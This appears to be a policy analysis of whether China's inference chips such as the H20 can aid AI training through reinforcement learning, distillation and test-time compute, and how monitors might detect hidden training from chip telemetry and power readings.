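The next step is to score the rollouts. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run tests on code. For tasks without a clear right answer, a second model can judge the rollouts, which requires more inference.

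The software then runs the rollouts back through the model and changes the weights so attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. One common method compares several attempts at the same problem. If they all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, and the developer may throw the attempts away.

Finally, the developer copies the new weights to the chips that generate, and the next cycle begins. In the simplest arrangement, the generating chips and the updating chips take turns waiting for each other. A faster arrangement lets the generating chips keep working with weights that are one version old. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on a model with 32 billion weights, the model learned about as well as it did with the slower method.

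A long rollout in RL may earn only a single score, whereas pre-training gives the model feedback on every token it predicts. RL therefore requires generating a lot of text relative to how much the model learns from it.

### Generation's share of the chip time

A model with N active weights (the ones it uses for a given token) needs about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to learn from it. Of those 6N, about 2N are for running the token through the model again and about 4N are for working out how each weight should change.

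Generation is thus only a quarter of the arithmetic, but it takes a much larger share of the time because chips do it inefficiently. An H100 with 30 rollouts in progress, far below its balance point of 295, can reach at most about 10% of its peak speed. The update processes thousands of tokens together, as pre-training does, and might reach 40%.

Take a 10,000-token rollout from a model the size of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which has 52 billion active weights. At those rates, generating it takes 10.5 seconds of one H100's time and learning from it takes 7.9, so generation accounts for 57%. If the developer keeps only one rollout in four, the chips spend 42 seconds generating for every 7.9 seconds of updating, and generation's share rises to 84%. The size of the model cancels out:

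*generation's share = (2k ÷ g) / (2k ÷ g + 6 ÷ u)*

Here k is the number of rollouts generated for each rollout used, g is utilisation during generation, and u is utilisation during the update.

The 10% and 40% utilisation figures are assumptions. They imply an average of 23% over the whole cycle, or 15% when the developer discards three rollouts in four. In estimating the cost of training runs, Epoch AI assumes 5–20% for RL as a whole and 15–35% for pre-training. Those ranges are assumptions too, but they suggest that 10% for generation is, if anything, too high.

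Measurements from Chinese laboratories support the same conclusion. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of generating a token and of training on one, on H800s and H20s, for models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. On a cluster with only one type of chip, generation and training take the same shares of chip time as of cost. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings of full cycles on 32 H800s for a model learning to fix software, and describes a production run at Alibaba.

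| Case | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|
| Assumed utilisation, every rollout used | 57% of chip time |
| Assumed utilisation, one rollout in four used | 84% of chip time |
| H800s, mathematics (Yan and colleagues) | 77–79% of chip time |
| H20s, mathematics (Yan and colleagues) | 29–30% of chip time |
| H800s, software tasks (Gao and colleagues) | 54% of cycle time |
| Alibaba production run (Gao and colleagues) | 83% of chips |

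The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H100, so its rows are the ones to compare with the example. If the updates in Yan and colleagues' tests ran at 40% utilisation, generation ran at only about 4%. In the software tasks, updates took 23% of the cycle, and most of the rest went on setting up the environments where the model tries out its code. Comparing generation with updates alone gives 70%.

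Generation takes a low share of the cycle on H20s because they update so slowly, not because they generate quickly. They do use more of their modest arithmetic speed when generating. Ant Group reached 675 tokens a second per H20 with DeepSeek-R1, which has about 37 billion active weights. That works out to 34% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. The throughput comes from ordinary inference rather than RL, and the percentages leave out the arithmetic on the cache.

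### How much of training is RL?

Developers rarely publish how they divide computing power between pre-training and RL. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model, which includes RL and the other stages after pre-training, used more than 10% as much computing power as pre-training. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 at pre-training scale.

*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a May article by the marketing company Digital Applied, gives a higher figure. It reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than for pre-training the base model. The article also claims that post-training now takes more compute than pre-training at frontier developers generally. One coding model is weak evidence for that, since tests can score code automatically and RL works especially well on coding.

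These ratios make it possible to estimate how much of an entire training run is inference.

| Chip time for RL, compared with pre-training | Inference if generation is 57% of RL | Inference if generation is 84% of RL |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 8% |
| Equal | 29% | 42% |
| Double | 38% | 56% |

A model trained like DeepSeek's V3.2 would be near the top of the table, unless "more than 10%" means much more than 10%. One trained like Grok 4 would be in the middle row. The bottom row is a guess at what RL-heavy models may look like in the future.

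The best recent evidence is about what RL achieves, not how much compute it uses. It relies on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that this loss does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something after pre-training must account for the difference.

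*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3, about 0.876, but scored only 137.

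In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to RL. Some of it also comes from o3's longer reasoning when it answers. SemiAnalysis finds that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. By contrast, OpenAI had increased pre-training compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

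A large gain in ability doesn't require an equally large share of the compute, though. Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on how RL scales, and thinks RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. But in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is fast becoming too expensive for most groups, much as pre-training had by early 2023. Both can be true if developers use the efficiency gains to do more RL.

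Anthropic has also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than a fiftieth of what the long-run trend suggests for the largest runs of late 2026. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes RL. A reply there notes that the biggest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models.

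If a leading model needs only 10²⁶ operations, a hundred thousand H20s could train it in about six and a half months at 40% utilisation. A run like Grok 4's would take them 2.7 years. A Chinese developer would also need methods as good as Anthropic's, and chips for the experiments before the final run. Still, a fleet of H20s looks considerably more useful for training if 10²⁶ operations are enough than if a leading model has to keep up with the trend in the largest runs.

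### Generating on H20s, updating on H800s

Generation and updates have different bottlenecks, so a developer can run them on different chips. Three groups of researchers working with Chinese companies have built systems that do this with the H20 and the faster H800.

Zhong and colleagues, at Peking University and the AI developer StepFun, used 32 H20s in a cloud data centre to generate rollouts for a 7-billion-weight model and H800s in a separate data centre to update it. The system sent each rollout back as soon as it was complete, so the H800s didn't have to wait for the whole batch. For the same hardware spending, this arrangement processed 1.23 to 1.31 times as many rollouts as using H800s for both jobs.

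The link between the two sites carried 80 gigabits a second, which would be far too slow for ordinary pre-training across sites. In RL, however, the sites exchange only rollouts, which are small, and one copy of the new weights per cycle. Zhong and colleagues estimate that sending a model with 72 billion weights would take under ten seconds, less than 2% of a cycle. At two bytes per weight, it would take at least 14 seconds, still a minor delay.

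Gao and colleagues, at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found the transfer slower in practice. Sending the weights of a 32-billion-weight model took 127 seconds over a faster link, and the generating chips needed another 30 seconds to load them. Their system cuts the delay to under ten seconds by moving the weights while the chips keep working.

Yan and colleagues, some of them from Ant Group, compared three clusters with about the same rental cost: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster trained 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the single-type clusters. In the overall results, their system, AReaL-Hex, trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as existing systems that ran on one type of chip with the same budget. Per token, H20s were 2.72 times as cost-efficient as H800s at generation, while H800s were 3.12 times as cost-efficient at updates.

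By their figures, the total cost of generating a token and training on it using only H20s is within 6% of the cost using H800s at every model size. If the developer discards three rollouts in four, H20s cost a little over half as much as H800s. By this measure the H20, supposedly a poor training chip, is as good a buy for RL as the banned H800. However, the researchers found that updates became less efficient when spread over many H20s, so these figures understate the cost of using a large H20 cluster. Their models were also small, and solved mathematical problems with short prompts and long answers.

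AI agents are a less favourable case for the H20. An agent that fixes software may take 30 to 50 turns, and after each one the model has to read the result of its last action. This reading, called prefill, needs arithmetic speed. Gao and colleagues gave the same tasks to a set of six H20s and a set of two H800s that cost about the same. On a game that takes many turns, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. The H20s were faster on mathematics, taking 49 to 79% of the H800s' time.

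RollArt therefore sends each type of task to the chip that suits it. Using 96 H800s and 32 H20s, it cut the time per cycle by a factor of 1.31 to 2.05 compared with other systems on 128 H800s. The 2.05 figure is against a system that alternates between generation and updates, so much of that gain comes from better scheduling. The 1.31 figure is against a system that already overlaps the two, and Gao and colleagues find a gap of about that size consistent with the effect of the chip mix alone. In a separate test at equal cost, with 32 H800s reserved for updates, generation on a mix of the two chips was 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as on H800s alone. Generation on H20s alone was the slowest.

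| System | Work on H20s | Comparison at similar hardware cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamRL | All generation, in a separate data centre | H800s only | 1.23–1.31× |
| AReaL-Hex | Mainly generation | Existing systems on one type of chip | 1.31–1.50× |
| RollArt | Generation for mathematics and simple games | H800s only | 1.12–1.37× |

Gains of this size are moderate, and a company that could buy any number of H800s might not pursue them. But Chinese companies can't buy as many as they want, so saving H800s matters more to them than saving money.

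In a week-long production run on more than 3,000 chips, Alibaba trained a model with hundreds of billions of weights for Qoder, its coding product. Five chips generated rollouts for every one that updated the model. Even with that ratio, inference held the run back, because the updating chips spent up to 62% of a cycle waiting for rollouts. Gao and colleagues don't break the cluster down by type of chip.

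### Synthetic data and distillation

Besides RL, a developer can turn inference into a better model through synthetic data. A model writes training text, such as worked solutions, rewritten documents or examples of good conversations, and the developer trains the same model or a new one on it. Lambert describes the usual recipe for post-training as several rounds in which the model writes new answers, a second model scores them, and the developer trains on the results. One option is to train only on the best answers.

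In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes text that a weaker or smaller one, the student, learns to imitate. Generating the text can take far more compute than training the student on it. If the teacher has ten times as many active weights as the student, generating a token takes 20 operations for every 6 that the student needs to learn from it. With the same assumed utilisation as before, 93% of the chip time is inference. Training the student on the text four times would reduce that share to 77%, and reusing the text for several students can reduce it further.

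The Institute for Progress argues that synthetic data makes inference chips more valuable to developers. For distillation, this depends on where the teacher model runs. A Chinese developer that distils its own large model needs inference chips to run it. One that collects answers from an American model over the internet uses the American company's chips, and would gain little from buying H20s for that purpose.

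Neither technique needs fast links between the chips that generate the text, and a developer can store the text for months before using it. The developer could generate it on inference chips that are idle at night. This is harder with RL because rollouts become outdated as the model's weights change.

### What still needs training chips

Defenders of the distinction can reply that all of this starts from a strong pre-trained model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that other AI methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pre-training. Pre-training is also improving quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If that continues, a country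 that can't pre-train new models will fall behind however much RL it does on old ones.

This is right about what RL needs, but it supports the policy less than it seems to. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Meituan, already have strong pre-trained models, and anyone can download many of them. Withholding training chips can slow down the next generation of models, but Chinese companies could still use H20s to build on the ones they have today. It's also unclear how much of OpenAI's recent progress came from more chips. Better methods may explain a lot of it, and chip export controls don't stop methods from spreading.

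RL also needs some chips that are good at updates. At Alibaba's ratio, these make up one chip in six. Chinese companies bought H800s legally until late 2023 and have obtained faster chips since, so the leading companies probably have enough to start with.

Adding H20s to such a stock can greatly increase the amount of RL a developer can do. With five chips generating for every one doing updates, a developer with 12,000 H800s would use 10,000 to generate and 2,000 for updates. If it bought about 50,000 H20s, which have as much memory bandwidth as 60,000 H800s, it could move all the generation to them, use all 12,000 H800s for updates, and do six times as much RL. The H20s would cost about $600 million at 2025 prices. If the developer used them for pre-training instead, they would add the arithmetic speed of only 7,500 H800s and raise its pre-training capacity by about 60%.

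Six is an upper estimate because it assumes memory bandwidth limits all generation. For agents that read long files, the developer would have to keep some H800s for prefill. Even a gain half that size would be far more than one would expect from the H20's arithmetic speed.

For pre-training, the distinction between training and inference chips still holds reasonably well, because using H20s is possible but expensive. For RL, each kind of chip makes the other more useful, so H20 sales would most help the Chinese developers that already have a few thousand good training chips, which are also the ones closest to the frontier. A rule that withholds only training chips would also push developers towards RL. Kaplan similarly argues that limits on pre-training loss would encourage companies to use smaller pre-trained models and heavier RL.

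## What does inference compute add after a model is trained?

Training fixes a model's weights, but the model's performance still depends on the computing power its user uses for each task, which researchers call test-time compute. Chips that only run trained models could therefore still matter strategically.

### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to improve a trained model's answers with more inference compute is to let it reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and corrects mistakes before it answers. An agent can also run code or search files and use the results to choose its next step. Generating this text is decode work, which suits an H20, although an agent that reads a lot also needs compute for prefill, the processing of its input.

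A user can also have the model attempt a problem many times. If it succeeds 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The user then has to recognise the success, for instance by running tests on a program. More attempts don't help with a problem the model can never solve. The attempts don't depend on one another, so they can run on scattered servers with slow links.

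A team of agents combines the two methods. The agents work in parallel, each on a long line of reasoning, and share partial results.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) compared long runs with repeated attempts on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes and speeding up code. It used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a model makes one set of n attempts and another of m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one is in the first set are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task.

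At first, several of the four agent systems tested gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the agents learned from their earlier work. By 100 million tokens, all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so starting over would have been a better use of the computing power. On one packing problem, three parallel runs beat a single run with the same total budget by 264 points, producing the better result about 82% of the time. The three runs also beat ten short runs by 355 points. These agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may keep improving for longer.

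### How much more spending buys

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures an agent's "time horizon" in hacking. This is the length of task, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need, that the agent completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million per task, increases the leading models' horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

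The gains from inference compute vary a lot by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed six models much more inference compute than testers normally do.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
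| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics test used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving between one and two more. The gains on the two computing tests were small partly because their budgets were already large. In medicine, by contrast, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can with code or mathematics.

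Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, mostly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones did. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but a much larger budget barely raised its success rate.

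### Ten thousand agents and a $168 intrusion

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working in parallel and exchanging messages, found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

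That is an average of 410,000 tokens a second. Ant Group reached 675 tokens a second per H20 with DeepSeek-R1, so about 600 H20s could match that rate. They would have cost about $7 million in 2025. OpenAI's model is probably larger than DeepSeek-R1, and its agents also had to read each other's messages, so the real requirement could be many times higher. But even 6,000 H20s would be only 0.4% of the roughly 1.5 million that China imported before the April 2025 ban.

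China therefore has enough chips for an effort of this size, but it may not have had a good enough model. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It published no comparison with a weaker model or a smaller team, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the number of agents. Fewer than 100 agents solved a related problem on the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between groups.

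Test results that AISI published in December distinguish more clearly between the effect of the model and the effect of spending. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of the runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
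|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company could be harder to break into.

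At these prices, a shortage of chips would hardly stop someone from running a single attack. The better model succeeded where the weaker one had failed, and the next model cut the cost by 60%. Inference capacity matters more for how many attacks someone can run at once. A million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

### Security and economic claims

The case that inference chips threaten security is strongest for cyber operations, where testers have measured the effect of extra inference compute. The extra compute may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised agents' success on a set of hacking challenges but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating attacks. This comparison rests on only one test of each kind, and defenders can also use hacking agents to find their own weaknesses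 first.

The evidence on military use is thinner. In July 2025, twenty former national security officials and experts warned the Commerce Department that the H20 would support autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions, as The Decoder reported. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* cites dozens of tenders in which the Chinese military sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. The tenders show that the military wants such tools but don't establish that it lacks the chips to run them.

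ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems together use the equivalent of 45,000 H100s. Of all its estimates, ChinaTalk is least confident in this one. If it is roughly right, Beijing could meet the military's needs with a small part of China's compute, and a shortage would hurt ordinary companies first.

Automated AI research could matter more than either, because better AI would help produce still better AI. Somala's *Ban the H20* argues that more inference capacity lets a country run more research agents in parallel, and that a small early lead could compound, but it gives no measurements. The Navier–Stokes result makes the idea more credible, since it shows a large team of agents doing original research. But a new training method has to be tested in experiments, unlike a mathematical proof, which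 a computer can check. As Somala acknowledges, those experiments take training compute, so inference chips alone would not be enough.

The economic argument is about how widely China can use its models. *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) contends that H20s threaten American competitiveness mainly by letting China serve more users and run more agents, whether or not its models improve. IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million people a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly served.

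The number of chatbot users is a poor guide to demand for inference compute. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users in China need the equivalent of only about 1,000 H100s, while companies that build AI into their own software need about 50,000, the largest share of inference. Agents that work for hours would raise demand further.

There is good evidence that some Chinese developers lack inference capacity. The Asia Society reports that Zhipu limited daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier number when demand overwhelmed its servers, and that DeepSeek has had repeated service problems. It is much less clear how much economic growth more chips would bring, because counting users or tokens doesn't measure what a company gains from them.

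### How inference chips free training chips

A company can also use inference chips to free up other chips for training, which is called substitution. If it serves customers with fast chips, it can buy H20s for that job and move the fast chips to training.

A company with 10,000 H800s might use 6,000 to serve customers and 4,000 to train models. It could buy 6,000 H20s for about $72 million at 2025 prices. How much this helps depends on how many H20s it takes to do the work of one H800. Measurements by Yan and colleagues imply that one H20 can generate about as much text as one H800. But with long prompts or very large batches, it takes 6.7 H20s to replace one H800.

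| Use of the 6,000 H20s | H800s freed | Training capacity, in H800s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 4,900 | 22% |
| Serving customers, one H20 per H800 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 150% |
| Serving customers, three H20s per H800 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| Serving customers, 6.7 H20s per H800 | 900 | 4,900 | 22% |

Using H20s to serve customers frees H800s for training. In the best case, this adds nearly seven times as much training capacity as training on the H20s would. In the worst case, it adds the same amount. The freed H800s can also join an existing cluster, while a training run on H20s would need a new one.

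The example assumes the company was using its best chips to serve customers, which may not be true. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers need chips such as the H800 for training, so many have probably already reserved them for that. Somala says that older chips can still do 60–70% as much inference as the current generation, and that China has many of them in scattered sites unsuited to large training runs. If a company already serves customers from such chips, buying H20s would not free up any chips useful for training.

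Unmet demand has a similar effect. A company in Zhipu's position might use every new H20 to serve customers it had been turning away and keep its H800s on their current work. Leicht gives no example of a company that has used new inference chips to free other chips for training. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips between the two, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

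ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters train models for about four months a year and then sit idle or switch to inference. A company with enough H20s to serve its customers could instead use its training chips for training all year, if it had enough useful experiments to run.

### Does only the total matter?

If companies can easily move work between chips, controlling only one kind makes little sense. On the total-compute view, China's total computing power is what counts. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) took this position in a letter to Lutnick, calling aggregate computing power the engine of AI progress. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%. It argued that a country with less compute can still train a few excellent models but will struggle to deploy AI widely and to test as many ideas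 as a country with more.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, gives another reason to look at total compute. He expects training and deployment to become harder to tell apart, as happened with AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned by playing against itself.

The total is hard to define because it depends on the measure used. In arithmetic speed, 1.3 million H20s equal 195,000 H100s, but in memory bandwidth they equal about 1.55 million. A total based on arithmetic therefore gives little weight to the chips that are best at decode.

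China's compute is also hard to measure. ChinaTalk put it at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating demand. The demand estimate assumes that only 20% of the chips are in use at any moment, and it ranges from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. IAPS says that selling China the maximum of about 890,000 H200-class chips would raise its processing power by more than 250% over a projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most about 356,000 H200s, which must leave out most of the chips in ChinaTalk's count.

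Even an accurate total would not show who controls the chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that AI strength depends on how much compute a single project has. It estimates that DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's advanced chips and OpenAI 5–10%. If Beijing combined several companies' chips, China could train a much larger model without importing more.

Leicht objects to a ban on inference chips because limiting China's total compute means limiting its economy, and the same objection applies here. ChinaTalk's figures support this. It thinks about 77% of the chips China needs at a minimum do inference. If inference grew fivefold and training stayed the same, that share would reach 94%, so a fixed cap would increasingly restrict everyday use. Leicht accepts that limiting total compute might still be the right policy, but does not accept that it is a narrow technical measure.

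Supporters of selling inference chips can also reply that the best model available limits what any amount of inference can achieve. Zero Energy is good evidence for this, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed a test that GPT-6.2 Astra passed for $168. On this view, withholding training chips still protects the American lead, even if China can run its own models at a huge scale.

China can get a better model without training one, because developers publish the weights of many strong models. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in AISI's cyber tests. AISI later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, the inference chips China already owns will become more useful as soon as the new weights are published.

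## Can a monitor tell training from inference?

If Washington let Chinese companies buy chips only for running models, someone would have to check how the chips were used. Detecting ordinary training looks feasible. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) could tell training from other work about 98% of the time, using readings as simple as a chip's temperature and power draw. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to detect, because most of the chips in an RL run may be doing inference. A monitor could correctly classify their work as inference even though the run produces a new model.

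### The marks that training leaves

When a model reads a text, data passes through its layers once, from first to last, in what engineers call the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can shift the extra energy use around but can't avoid it without giving up the changes to the weights.

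After the backward pass, the chip updates the model's weights in a step called the optimizer update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a chip and found that this step made training particularly easy to recognise.

Training also takes more memory than inference, and the chips in a training cluster have to exchange results at every step. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, and their power draw drops by about 30% during each exchange. A chatbot service has no such regular cycle because the mix of requests it is answering changes at every step, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

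No single reading is enough to tell training from inference, though. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity would be enough, and found that 101 of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training. Prefill, which resembles pre-training, was one of the main sources of this overlap. A monitor therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

Training and inference probably look more alike on an H20 than on an H100, because a busy service can keep the H20's slower processor occupied. Ant Group's H20s reached 34% of their 16-bit peak, not far below what a good training run achieves.

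### Nine counters and 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia builds into its chips. The counters measure how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and the rest of its server. Software can read them once a second without slowing the chip, and they reveal nothing about a model's weights or data.

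The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 that they had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier of 400 decision trees that vote to label each run in 30-second stretches.

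Over five rounds, they also devised new ways to disguise training, tested them on the classifier, and retrained it on the ones that evaded detection.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All kinds of work, on runs new to the classifier | 98.2% accuracy |
| A chip model new to the classifier | at least 99.4% accuracy |
| New disguises spread over several chips | at least 99.6% detected |
| New disguises, by someone without access to the classifier | 95.2% accuracy on average |
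| New disguises, by someone who had studied the classifier | 43–87% detected |
| Disguises the classifier had already trained on | 100% detected |

The result for several chips is encouraging, because nobody trains a leading model on a single chip. The 43–87% figure is for the hardest case, which Rahman and Tajdari compare to a developer stealing the regulator's software and planning its work around that software. When first used, these disguises got past the existing classifier up to 94% of the time, but the classifier caught them all once it had seen examples. The advantage therefore lies with whichever side adapted last, and an operator can keep a new disguise secret for as long as it works.

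The largest machine in the tests had eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. All the chips came from Nvidia, so the results don't cover Huawei's. None was an H20, although the classifier's success on unfamiliar Nvidia chips suggests this matters less. Rahman and Tajdari also didn't test a service that answers many users at once, which is how a Chinese company would mostly use H20s, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown.

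Rahman and Tajdari's most important assumption is that nobody can falsify the readings. Otherwise, a chip owner who controls the software could send the monitor false numbers. They conclude that the remaining problem is to build hardware that protects the readings from the chip's owner.

### Three false alarms for every true one

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. The one in this study caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

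If inspectors monitored 10,000 sites and 1% of them trained covertly, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 cheating sites. It would also flag about 303 of the 9,900 honest sites, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. If the cheating sites used the hardest disguises and the classifier caught 43 of them, about one alarm in eight would be correct. Even if the classifier caught every cheating site, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine alarms in ten to be correct.

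The example classifies each site only once. A real monitor would check every chip continuously, and a day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a chip running only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day.

Inspectors could respond by acting only on alarms that persist or that a second method confirms. A second check with the same error rates would cut the 303 false alarms to about nine and keep 98 of the true ones, provided its errors were independent of the first's. That condition would be hard to meet, because a site that mainly does prefill might look like training to both methods. It might also look that way all day, so waiting for alarms to persist would not rule it out either.

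### Sensors outside the chip

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's own counters can measure the electricity it draws from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply to a chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, and the classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of them.

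*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection under the fourth was between 48 and 88%, and that adding a test for the optimizer update raised it to at least 98%. Kimpson also tried two published versions of this classifier on new recordings. One labelled all the prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector could not have known in advance which error to expect.

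In Kimpson's own method, the inspector doesn't need to know what training looks like. The inspector first records the current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, and later looks for anything that differs. In 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200, this flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, under five kinds of disguise. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was working for only about half an hour of that time. The model was also tiny, with 168 million weights.

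An alarm from this method means only that the chip did something undeclared. The cause could be training, but it could also be a scientific simulation or an honest mistake in the paperwork, so someone has to investigate. The method also depends heavily on the first recording. A monitor based on a short recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If any training gets into the first recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor on known training.

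Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to detect training from the power supply of a whole building, where a meter is much easier to install and protect. Their software searches for the once-a-second rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It needs at least two meter readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

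Of the eight disguises tested, only one kind worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In the example of 10,000 sites, that would give 87 true alarms and about ten false ones. In small-scale tests, a developer using this disguise also needed 93% more computing power to train an equally good model.

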